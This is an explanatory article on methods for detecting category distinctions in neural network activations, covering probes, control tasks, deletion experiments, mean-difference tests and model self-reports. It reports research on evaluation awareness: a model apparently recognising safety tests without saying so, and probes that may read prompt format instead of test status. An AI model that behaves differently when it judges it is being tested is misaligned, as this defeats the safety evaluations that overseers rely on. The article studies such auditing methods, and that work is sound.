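# Detecting learned category distinctions in neural network activations without verbal output

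## What is a learned category distinction, and why look for it inside the network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long chain of simple calculations. The intermediate results can differ systematically between two kinds of input even when the network's answers do not reflect the difference. This systematic difference is a category distinction. It is learned if training created it or made it larger than it already was in the input and the untrained network. Researchers test for learned distinctions to find out what a network has learned from its training data and to audit language models, whose answers do not show everything they compute.

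### Units, layers and tokens

The calculations take place in units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, usually applies one more simple function, and passes on a single number, called its activation for that input. Units are arranged in layers, each working on the results of the layer before, and the activations of one layer form a vector. The weights start at random values. Training then compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, over a very large number of examples.

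A language model is a neural network trained mostly to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In a model whose layers have 4,096 dimensions, each layer produces an activation vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. An experimenter gives the model animal names (otter, heron, goat) and tool names (chisel, pliers, rake) and stores one middle layer's activation vector at the last token of each name. The experimenter uses the last token because the model processes text in order and has not processed the whole name until then.

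The layer maps each name x to a vector h(x). It has a category distinction if the vectors for animal names follow a different distribution from those for tool names, and if the difference also holds for names that were not used to find it. Without the second condition, almost any two lists of names would qualify, because with 4,096 numbers per name and a few hundred names, some combination of the numbers will separate them.

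### Four claims about animals and tools

"The network distinguishes animals from tools" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A distinction between categories may mean only that they differ in the input. Animal names might be shorter than tool names, more common, or split into fewer tokens. Properties like these, which differ between the categories but don't define them, are called surface features. One can test for them using the names alone, by counting letters, looking up word frequencies, or training a simple classifier on the text and measuring its accuracy. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes a check of this type, which compares probes (classifiers trained on stored activations) with classifiers given only the wording or a general numerical summary of the sentence, using queries whose wording is misleading.

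A second meaning is that the categories differ in the activations. The evidence is a set of recordings, a test on new names, and a comparison with the result for shuffled labels. This standard is weak, since a layer that merely carried word length forward would meet it if word length differed between the categories. The activations also cannot hold more information about the category than the name does. If C is the category, X the name and H the activation vector, and the weights are fixed, then I(C;H) ≤ I(C;X), where I is the information that one quantity carries about another. Anyone with a dictionary can already tell the category from the name "chisel". A network can change how easily a readout, meaning anything that turns activations into a category judgement, can extract that information.

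Showing that training produced the difference also requires comparing the trained network with the untrained one on the same names, because even a network with random weights turns different spellings into different vectors.

Finally, the network may use the distinction, meaning that its later calculations and its output depend on it. Recordings cannot establish this, because a difference can sit in a layer without affecting anything downstream, so the evidence has to come from intervention. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use an experiment on Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 as their benchmark. The prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal pattern associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the experimenters replaced that pattern with one for California,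 the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld point out that the patterns belonged to a substitute network that imitates the original, although the changed answer came from the original. In the running example, one would shift the vector for "chisel" towards the animal names and check whether the model's continuation of the sentence changes accordingly.

### Why the output is a poor test

Asking a modern language model whether a chisel is an animal or a tool would work and be much easier than examining its activations, but in many other cases a network's output doesn't reveal the distinction. Most text doesn't require the category, so it doesn't show up in the output. An image network with separate output classes for "hammer" and "saw" but none for "tool" can't label the group, however differently its layers respond to tools. Some distinctions have no common word in any language.

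A model can also give a wrong answer even when its activations would support the right one. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge as the case where some scoring method that reads the model's internals ranks correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than any method limited to what the model expresses. It reports hidden knowledge in three language models, with an average relative gap of 40%. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 phrasings of the question. For almost every phrasing, the model was more accurate when given written descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. A model's failure to report a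 category may therefore reflect a limited ability to report rather than the absence of a learned distinction.

However, a distinction missing from a language model's answer may still be present in its output scores. The model scores every possible next token, but the visible answer shows only the highest-scoring token. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) traces yes-or-no verdicts on validity from the activations to the answer and finds that the loss occurs at the last step. The margin between the scores for "yes" and "no" still ranked valid cases above invalid ones, without a probe or any training. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, the direction that the output layer reads achieved 75% of the class separation of the best probe direction, and at 4 billion weights the two were indistinguishable. Researchers should therefore check the output scores before claiming that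 a distinction exists only inside the network.

### What happens when models report on their own activations

A language model can also answer questions about itself, so researchers could ask it what its activations contain, but they can check the answer only if they already know the contents. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) solved this by adding known content to the activations. Lindsey gave a Claude model the request "Tell me about" followed by each of 50 random words, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words to get one vector per word. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, asked whether it noticed anything, and added one of the vectors to a layer while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning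 the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models made no false reports. The vectors also produced no extra "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", so they were not simply pushing the model towards "yes".

These results are discouraging for the idea of detecting category distinctions by asking the model. The experimenter knew the pattern was present, yet even under the best conditions the model failed to report it correctly in about four trials out of five. When the model was asked the vaguer question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", its answers suggested awareness of the injection in only 2 of 50 trials. Base models, which have not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an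 assistant, reported so many injections that had not happened that none had a net score above zero. Injection is an unnatural situation, as Lindsey stresses, so the miss rate for naturally occurring patterns could be higher or lower.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the successes mean, because a model might notice that something about the trial is odd without inspecting its activations in any special way. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B, which had detected injections well in the original two-way design, also classified these prompts as injections. Given three options (altered text, altered activations, no interference), it performed near chance. Gemma-3-27B mostly chose "no interference", and Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported any interference.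 *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports signs of injection detection in another open model, Qwen-32B, but leaves open whether these signs would pass this stricter test.

The same paper re-examines a task in which a model sees sentences with labels derived from its own activations and must predict the label of a new sentence. Classifiers that saw only the input did about as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the more common label.

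Singh and colleagues also object in principle to inferring introspection from behaviour alone. In the strong sense, introspection requires a second-order process, one that takes another of the system's own calculations as its object. Using activations is not enough, because every calculation in a language model does that, including the one that labels a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Correct answers cannot show whether a separate second-order process exists, so evidence about the mechanism is also needed. As a first step towards such evidence, they cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), in which a learned vector raised Gemma-3-27B's detection reports by about 75% and left the underlying computation largely intact. If reports can change that much while the underlying computation stays largely the same, they are a poor measure of it.

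The experiments behind this critique are limited because Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested, and their results varied considerably with the concept and the wording of the prompt. The argument of principle does not depend on which model is tested, but it does not affect the four claims about animals and tools, because none of them requires introspection. If intervening on a pattern changes the model's answer, the pattern has a causal role, whether or not the model can report on it.

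### When a second model describes the activations

Another approach uses a second language model, instead of the first, to produce the report. The second model receives the first model's activation vector and describes it in ordinary English. It might describe the vector for "chisel" as "a woodworking tool" because the layer represents tools as a category, but it might also have recovered only the word from the vector and supplied the rest from its own knowledge of chisels.

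Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, found that this happens. They used factual questions, such as the currency of a country, to compare two description methods with a baseline given only the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, the better method and the baseline both answered 64% correctly. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68% and the better method 61%. They then trained the first model on biographies of people with invented attributes that were absent from the second model's training data. Both methods scored zero on every attribute. In a follow-up, they trained the second model on material from the same invented world, and it still scored zero. A simple probe on the first model's activations reached 25%, against a chance level of 10%, so the activations contained information that the descriptions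 missed.

A newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, checks one model's description of an activation vector by having another model rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both models for a close match. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) recovered 60 to 80% of the variance. Some descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a scenario as a safety test when its written reasoning never mentioned one. The researchers also report that the descriptions contain false statements about the input at a substantial rate, and they support their main findings by other means. In one case, the description of a half-finished couplet pointed to a planned rhyme on "rabbit". They rewrote the description around "mouse", converted the edit into a change of the activations,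 and altered the rhyme in about half of the attempts. This intervention provides the evidence that the model uses the planned rhyme.

A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but according to Šekrst and Geld, it does not show that the description is true. For instance, a state that tracked artificial-looking prompts would respond to the same manipulations as a belief about being under test. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether one released autoencoder's own rebuilding model could tell true descriptions from false ones. The true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against rivals that differed from it in a single false claim, it won only 60.2% of the time (35 comparisons, standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from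 chance. The sample is small and the work is a draft, but this weakness matters for detecting categories because two descriptions may differ only in whether they say "tool" or "animal". Descriptions are therefore useful for suggesting which distinctions to look for, but the test itself has to use the activations.

### Infants and animals

Psychologists face the same problem with subjects who cannot speak. They may show an infant one animal picture after another until its attention drops, and then a picture of a tool. If the infant looks longer at the tool, it has registered some difference, though perhaps only one of shape or brightness. Lindsey similarly notes that people who cannot speak or write can presumably still introspect. Researchers can also record brain activity. In frequency tagging, for example, they present items at fixed rates and look for brain responses at those same rates.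 With a network, unlike with an infant, experimenters can record every activation, alter one layer and run the same input again, and compare the network with an untrained copy.

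## What does a trained probe show?

If a probe trained on stored activations from one layer of a network sorts new animal and tool names correctly, the layer's activations differ between the two categories in a way that this kind of classifier can detect. The result does not show that training the network produced the difference or that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the method's heyday between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as grammatical categories and sentence length from a layer.

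### Training and testing

Suppose an experimenter has 600 animal names and 600 tool names. For each name, the experimenter stores the activation vector h, as before, and a label y, which is 1 for an animal and 0 for a tool. The experimenter trains the probe on 1,000 randomly chosen names and tests it on the other 200.

The usual probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

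p(animal | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training searches for the weights w and the constant b that make the following loss as small as possible over the N training names:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum grows when the probe gives the correct category a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, and the experimenter sets its strength, λ. The points where p is 0.5 form a flat boundary through the 4,096-dimensional space, and w is perpendicular to it. Researchers therefore call the probe linear and call w "the probe direction".

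The experimenter then applies the finished probe to the 200 test names and counts the correct answers. Many studies also report the AUC (or AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen animal name gets a higher score than a randomly chosen tool name. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC does not depend on where the experimenter sets the cut-off between the categories.

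Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Reporting only the best of, say, 32 test scores would make the method look better than it is, so the experimenter should use a third set of names to choose the layer. Belinkov (2021) writes in *Probing Classifiers* that the score depends on the network, the choice of probe and the data used for probing. A score such as Belinkov's example of 87.8 can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

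### Why the test names have to be new

On the training names, a linear probe with this many weights will succeed whatever the labels are. To see why, assign each name a target tᵢ of +1 or −1 by flipping a coin, and look for weights that hit every target exactly:

w·hᵢ + b = tᵢ, for i = 1, …, 1,000

These are 1,000 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns (the 4,096 weights and b). If none of the points lies in the flat surface through the others, the equations are independent and have a solution for every possible set of coin flips, with 3,097 dimensions of freedom left over. A perfect score on the training names is therefore no evidence of a category distinction. Collecting more names helps only slowly. By a classical counting result, a flat boundary in this space can still produce half of all possible labellings of 8,194 points.

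A probe trained on coin-flip labels will be right about new names half the time on average. With 200 test names, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 57% would be only two standard errors above chance.

If "chisel" occurs in ten sentences, and six of them are in the training set, the probe can get the other four right by recognising the word, even though those sentences are new. The experimenter should therefore keep all occurrences of a name on the same side of the split, and keep closely related names such as "hammer" and "sledgehammer" together. The probe could still use surface features such as word length, which carry over from old names to new ones, so these need separate baselines.

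### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A sufficiently flexible probe, trained on enough labelled examples, could learn to predict the category from any vector that identifies the word, much as it could from the spelling. A high score would then reflect what the probe learned in training, and the layer would be supplying little more than the word's identity.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using a control task to test how well a probe can do by memorising. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "chisel" might be tagged as a past-tense verb everywhere. The network cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so the probe can do well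 only by memorising which word has which tag. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

They trained several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and got these results for part of speech (in percent, with selectivity in percentage points):

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
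| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the meaningless one. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than it seems. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help. A smaller hidden layer did help, and it barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

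Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer. Differences in accuracy between layers may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can recognise individual words.

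For the animal and tool names, the control task adds little if the experimenter has split the data by name. No probe can guess the random label of a name it has never seen, so every probe scores about 50% on the control, and subtracting that score doesn't change how the probes compare. The split already rules out memorisation of single words, but the probe may still have learned some regularity by itself, such as a tendency of tool names to end in "-er". Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to whole sentences.

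### A reply in terms of information

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the worry that a probe may merely have learned the task. It defines probing as the estimation of I(C;H), the mutual information between the category and the activations:

I(C;H) = Ent(C) − Ent(C|H)

Ent(C) is the uncertainty about the category before anyone looks at the activations, which is 1 bit if half the names are animals. Ent(C|H) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Calculating it requires the true probability of each category given each vector, which nobody knows. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) accordingly treats the probe as an approximation to that true distribution. Errors in the approximation can only raise the probe's expected loss on new names, so that

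Ent(C) − (expected loss in bits) ≤ I(C;H)

and a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, learning the task and probing for structure are the same thing, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. Restricting themselves to linear probes would only make the estimate worse.

The argument is sound, but the name alone determines the category. So if every name produces a different vector, I(C;H) is 1 bit at every layer, both before and after training. Even an ideal estimate would be the same for a layer that groups the names into animals and tools as for one that only passes the letters along. Mutual information is therefore the wrong quantity for finding a learned distinction.

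The alternative is to measure how easily a probe can extract the category. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this as the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender and receiver can, for instance, train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the probes' predictions to compress the next ones. A label to which the probes give probability q then takes −log₂ q bits to send.

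The labels for the 1,000 training names would take 1,000 bits to encode without a probe. If the probe at one layer is useless for the first 100 labels and then gives the right category a probability of 0.95, each later label takes 0.074 bits, and the total is about 167 bits. At another layer, the probe might need 800 labels to become equally good, for a total of about 815 bits. Both probes end up with the same accuracy, and both layers carry the same information about the category, but a probe needs far fewer examples to learn to read it from the first layer.

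A linear probe is a cruder version of the same idea, because it limits the readout to a weighted sum of activations instead of measuring the effort. This limit makes sense because the units of the next layer also begin by computing weighted sums, so the network itself could read any category that a linear probe can read in a single step. But the result always applies to a particular combination of layer and type of readout.

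### Why failure is weak evidence of absence

Low probe accuracy does not prove that a property is missing from the layer, although Belinkov quotes early studies that took it as a sign of this. There may be too few labelled names, the token may be badly chosen, or the category may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

A 2026 puzzle for AI safety researchers shows that a linear probe can miss a distinction a network has learned. A small network receives a short text as 384 numbers and judges eight independent yes-or-no features, including whether the text mentions food and whether it mentions a country. It gets each feature right more than 95% of the time. Linear probes on a hidden layer of 64 units reach AUCs of at least 0.995 for seven of the features, but the linear probe for "country" reaches 0.487, no better than chance. A probe with its own hidden layer reaches 0.987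 for "country".

The reason is that one direction carries two features. Let z be the position of a text along the direction for food. A positive z means that the text mentions food and a negative z that it doesn't, while a z close to zero, on either side, means that it mentions a country. With simplified values, the four kinds of text look like this:

| Text mentions | z | z² |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | +3 | 9 |
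| Food and a country | +1 | 1 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 |

If we rank the texts by z, those with a country fall between the other two groups. They rank higher in exactly half of the comparisons, which gives an AUC of 0.5. If we square z, a single cut-off separates the values of 1 from the values of 9. In the actual network, z² alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

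Training can also produce such a format. When a similar classifier was trained to defeat a linear readout of "country", the linear AUC fell to 0.519, but a nonlinear probe still reached 0.974 and the classifier was still correct about 95% of the time. An audit using only a linear probe would have missed a feature that the network was still using.

In the puzzle, the network's later layers recover "country" from the same activations, so we need not worry that the nonlinear probe has merely learned the task itself. An experimenter studying animal and tool names seldom has an output to compare with. If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the experimenter needs a control for what the nonlinear probe could have learned on its own.

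### Probes and the model's own answers

A probe is most useful where the model's answers are a poor guide to its activations. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared the two on the task of deciding whether a sentence from a company report or news article concerned environmental, social or governance matters. The sentences came from an existing collection in which three experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of the three topics.

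The researchers used four open models with 8 to 31 billion weights and left the weights unchanged. They trained a linear classifier on every layer except the earliest, then trained a logistic regression to combine the classifiers' scores into one prediction. They compared this prediction with the model's own answer to a yes-or-no question about the sentence. They scored that answer by the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the comparison covered the model's output scores as well as the visible word.

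The probe, trained on 1,000 sentences and tested on 500, was more accurate than the model's answer in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by an average of 6.1 percentage points. Nine of the twelve differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the other three were on the environmental topic, where both methods were close to maximum accuracy.

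The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on 1,000 sentences with the experts' labels, while the model was given only a definition. The probe could therefore learn where these experts draw the line between, say, a governance sentence and an ordinary one. Some of the 6.1 points may come from this advantage, although with only 100 labels the probe already matched the model's answer in eight of the twelve combinations.

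Classifiers that didn't use the probed models' activations also did well on the same sentences. A separate model that converts text into vectors, combined with logistic regression, scored 92.5% on the social topic, against 92.2% for the best probe. On governance, a classifier that saw only counts of words and word pairs came within 0.8 points of the best probe. So the study is good evidence that probes can measure a topic in text with little compute, but weaker evidence that these models hold knowledge that their answers conceal.

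### Test prompts and deployment prompts

Several recent studies examine whether language models distinguish tests from real use. Developers test a model's safety before release, and the results are misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Asking the model whether it is being tested is problematic because the question itself suggests a test.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B that separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 0.816. Random directions reached 0.517 and prompt length 0.584. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) got AUCs above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models, although a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of their outputs. Both teams found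 their directions by subtracting average activations, a simpler method than logistic regression.

Test prompts, however, tend to differ from real requests in format. Many are multiple-choice questions in a fixed layout, whereas real users write freely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used four sets of prompts to separate a prompt's format from whether it is a test. The first two sets were questions from standard benchmarks and real requests from users. The third contained real requests that another language model had rewritten in benchmark format. The fourth used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as a stand-in for tests in conversational form.

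Devbunova then trained logistic regression on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B, after matching the lengths of the benchmark questions and the user requests. One probe saw only these two usual sets in training, and the other saw all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests, at layer 24:

| Prompts | Trained on the two usual sets | Trained on all four |
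|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in conversational form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the format. It classified almost every real request as a test when the request was formatted like one, and it missed every conversational test. Rewriting the real requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

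Devbunova takes the second column as a sign that a probe can isolate the context of a prompt if training breaks the link with format. This seems a little generous, because all the conversational tests came from a single collection of dialogues and the probe could have reached 100% by recognising that collection. Devbunova also concedes that some of the sets are only stand-ins. The experiment gives much stronger evidence against the first probe than for the second.

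*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested probes on a model trained for research on this question, with similar results. The probes had to predict whether the model would produce a certain marker. The best of ten reached a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Another reached 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median of 0.485 over all four, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have greatly overstated its performance.

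### Does the network use what the probe reads?

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether the network uses the detected information in its later calculations. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on data where a certain property never varied, so the property couldn't help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

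To find out whether a network needs a distinction, experimenters remove it and watch what happens. The simplest method deletes the probe direction. If ŵ is the direction w scaled to length 1, the experimenter replaces each activation vector by

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

and lets the rest of the network continue from h′. All vectors now have the same value, zero, along ŵ, and the old probe can no longer tell them apart. Researchers have commonly taken a large drop in the network's performance as proof that it relied on the distinction, and a negligible drop as proof that it did not.

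*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the category can usually still be found in the activations after the deletion. For example, a layer might record the category twice, as h = (y, y), with y = +1 for animals and −1 for tools, while the probe reads only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one trained on these vectors reads the second number and is always right. The network's performance collapses if its later layers also read the first number, even though the category is still there. If they read the second number instead, performance stays the same, although the network depends on the category.

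Jiang found that the category also survived deletion in real networks, most of them small, with four layers. The networks had learned tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets or whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. In one case the probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion, and a newly trained probe scored 0.988 after it. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Training a second probe takes little compute and shows whether the deletion has removed anything. If the new probe succeeds, the experiment has not yet tested whether the network needs the category.

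The remedy is to train a probe, delete its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. Amnesic probing, which Jiang credits to Elazar and colleagues (2021), deletes all these directions together and measures the change in the network's behaviour. Jiang adds a comparison in which the same number of random directions are deleted, because deleting many directions can damage a network regardless of what information they contain.

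On two of Jiang's three tasks, deleting the whole set of directions overturned the earlier result. Deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' above-chance accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while deleting equally many random directions removed at most 3.9%. The random comparison was useful on the bracket task, where the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in a layer with only 128 dimensions. Deleting 100 random directions there was enough to remove between 31% and 64% of above-chance accuracy.

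One run had a different result. After 23 deletions, a new probe scored 51.4% (chance was 50%), and the network solved its task as well as before. In that run the property was easy to decode, but the network did not need it for the task, at least in any form that a linear probe could read at that layer.

The layer where a probe is most accurate can differ from the layer where deleting the probe direction does the most damage. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model that Jiang trained further on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where performance fell by 30.2 percentage points. An experimenter who intervened only at layer 11 would have underestimated the effect.

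For the animal and tool names, the experimenter would first need a behaviour that depends on the category, such as the model's preference for "eats" over "is made of" after a name. They would then delete directions until a new probe fails on unseen names, and compare the resulting change in preference with the change from deleting random directions. It would also be sensible to check that the model still handles unrelated sentences normally.

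All of this applies only to information that a linear probe can detect. In the puzzle network, the first linear probe for "country" performs at chance, so the procedure would stop before deleting any directions. The network would still recognise countries, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that that layer played no part in this.

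## Can subtracting average activations replace a probe?

Subtraction can replace a probe when the question is only whether a layer's average activations differ between two categories. The experimenter averages the activation vectors for the animal names, does the same for the tool names, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = m_A − m_T

This is the mean difference, a vector with one number for each unit. Like a probe, it requires names with category labels, but it does without a fitted classifier, so the experimenter has no weights to search for and no penalty to set. The drawback is that it misses any difference that leaves the averages equal, and it ignores how the units vary together. (Subtracting an untrained network's activations from a trained network's is a different comparison, which concerns what training changed.)

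### Testing one unit and a whole layer

Suppose one unit's activation averages 0.9 over 50 animal names and 0.6 over 50 tool names. To test whether chance could produce the 0.3 difference, the experimenter shuffles the 100 labels and recomputes the difference, 9,999 times in all. If 120 of the shuffled differences are at least as large as the real one, ignoring sign, then p = (120 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or about 0.012.

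This permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. If the category makes no difference to the activations, every assignment of the labels is equally probable, so the real labels are no more likely than shuffled ones to give an extreme result. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the rate of false alarms therefore matches the level the experimenter chose. The names must be interchangeable, however, so "hammer" and "sledgehammer" should share a label in every shuffle.

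At a threshold of 0.05, about 205 of 4,096 units would pass by chance. A common remedy is to record the largest standardised difference among all units in each shuffle, then accept only units whose real difference exceeds nearly all of these maxima.

To test the whole layer, the experimenter needs a single number, such as the squared length ‖d‖², the sum of the squared differences of all units. The experimenter again shuffles the labels but leaves each name's vector unchanged, which preserves the correlations between units. The test doesn't need a separate set of names, because chance patterns in the sample can inflate ‖d‖² as much for the shuffled labels as for the real ones.

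The classical alternative, Hotelling's test, also accounts for correlations between units, but it has to invert their covariance matrix. According to *A high-dimensional two-sample test for the mean using random subspaces* (2013), this is impossible when there are at least as many dimensions as items, as there are here. *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (2010) reports that the test loses power even before this point, as the number of dimensions approaches the number of items.

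### Using the mean difference as a readout

The mean difference can also classify new names. The experimenter computes h·d for each name and calls it an animal if the result is above a cut-off. This is a linear readout like the probe, but its weights come from a formula instead of training.

The two readouts can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose one unit's activation is y + s and another's is s, where y is +1 for animals and −1 for tools, and s is unrelated to the category, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The category averages differ only in the first unit, so d = (2, 0), and scoring names by d uses only that unit. If s is normally distributed, this gives the right category about 58% of the time. A probe can learn to subtract the second unit's activation from the first's, which leaves y and so always gives the right category.

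In real language models, subtracting average activations often detects a concept almost as well as a trained probe. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in text, using two layers each of the open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them containing it, and about 72 test texts. The mean difference reached an average AUC of 0.942 and a trained linear probe reached 0.940, a gap that was not statistically significant.

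A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so much of the task didn't require the activations. In the training data, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and the Gemma model wrote those without it, so both readouts could have picked up the writer's style instead of the concept. Style would help less on the test set, which included some harder texts, also by GPT-4o-mini, that used a word related to the concept in a different sense. Still, the study is better evidence that the two methods perform alike than that either isolates a concept.

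### Why distances come out too large

A large ‖d‖² doesn't necessarily mean that the categories are far apart. Let μ_A and μ_T be the averages over all possible animal and tool names, and let δ = μ_A − μ_T be the true difference. An average over a sample of names misses the true average by some random error, so m_A = μ_A + e_A and m_T = μ_T + e_T. Squaring the difference gives

‖d‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2δ·(e_A − e_T) + ‖e_A − e_T‖²

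The middle term is zero on average, but the last term is a square and can't cancel out. Let V be the total variance within a category, that is, the sum of the variances of all units, and assume that it is the same for both categories. The average of n names then has a total variance of V/n, and since the two errors are independent,

E‖d‖² = ‖δ‖² + V(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 4,096 units of variance 1 and 50 names per category, the second term is 4,096 × (1/50 + 1/50), or about 164. Two categories with no true difference would therefore appear to be almost 13 apart, the square root of 164. A true difference of 0.2 standard deviations in every unit would add the same amount, about 164, to the squared distance.

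The permutation test still works, because the shuffled data contain the same bias. The bias becomes a problem when researchers use ‖d‖² to measure the size of a distinction or to compare layers. A layer with twice the variance has twice the bias, so a curve that rises with depth may only reflect increasing variance. Unequal samples have a similar effect. If one category had 10 names instead of 50, the bias would rise to about 492.

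*On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) describes this problem for brain recordings, where measurement noise makes distances too large and varies between people and brain regions. A network in ordinary use has no measurement noise, since the same name produces the same vector every time, so the error comes from the choice of names. If the experimenter only wanted to know how these 100 names differ, d would be exact.

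To remove the bias, the experimenter splits the names at random into two halves, each with 25 animals and 25 tools, and computes a mean difference in each. The estimate is the product d₁·d₂ instead of the square of one difference. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages to zero, and

E(d₁·d₂) = ‖δ‖²

If there is no true difference, the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 5, assuming independent units. Around half are negative. The experimenter should keep these, because rounding them up to zero would bring back a positive bias.

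A single split uses the data inefficiently. The bias comes only from multiplying each name by itself, so we can average the products over all pairs of different names instead. The 2010 test for gene sets does this, and in our example it lowers the standard deviation from about 5.1 to 3.6. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) also recommends that researchers stop using the current form of the cross-validated Euclidean distance. It found that a generalised form of cross-validation, which requires random splits, and a correction for the variation within each class were both more accurate and more reliable.

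Sampling error also distorts the direction of d. If the true squared distance is 16, d has a squared length of about 180, and its cosine with the true difference is about 0.3. The permutation test would probably still be significant, although most of the vector would be noise. Before interpreting d or using it in an intervention, experimenters should check that d₁ and d₂ point in similar directions.

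### Differences beyond the mean

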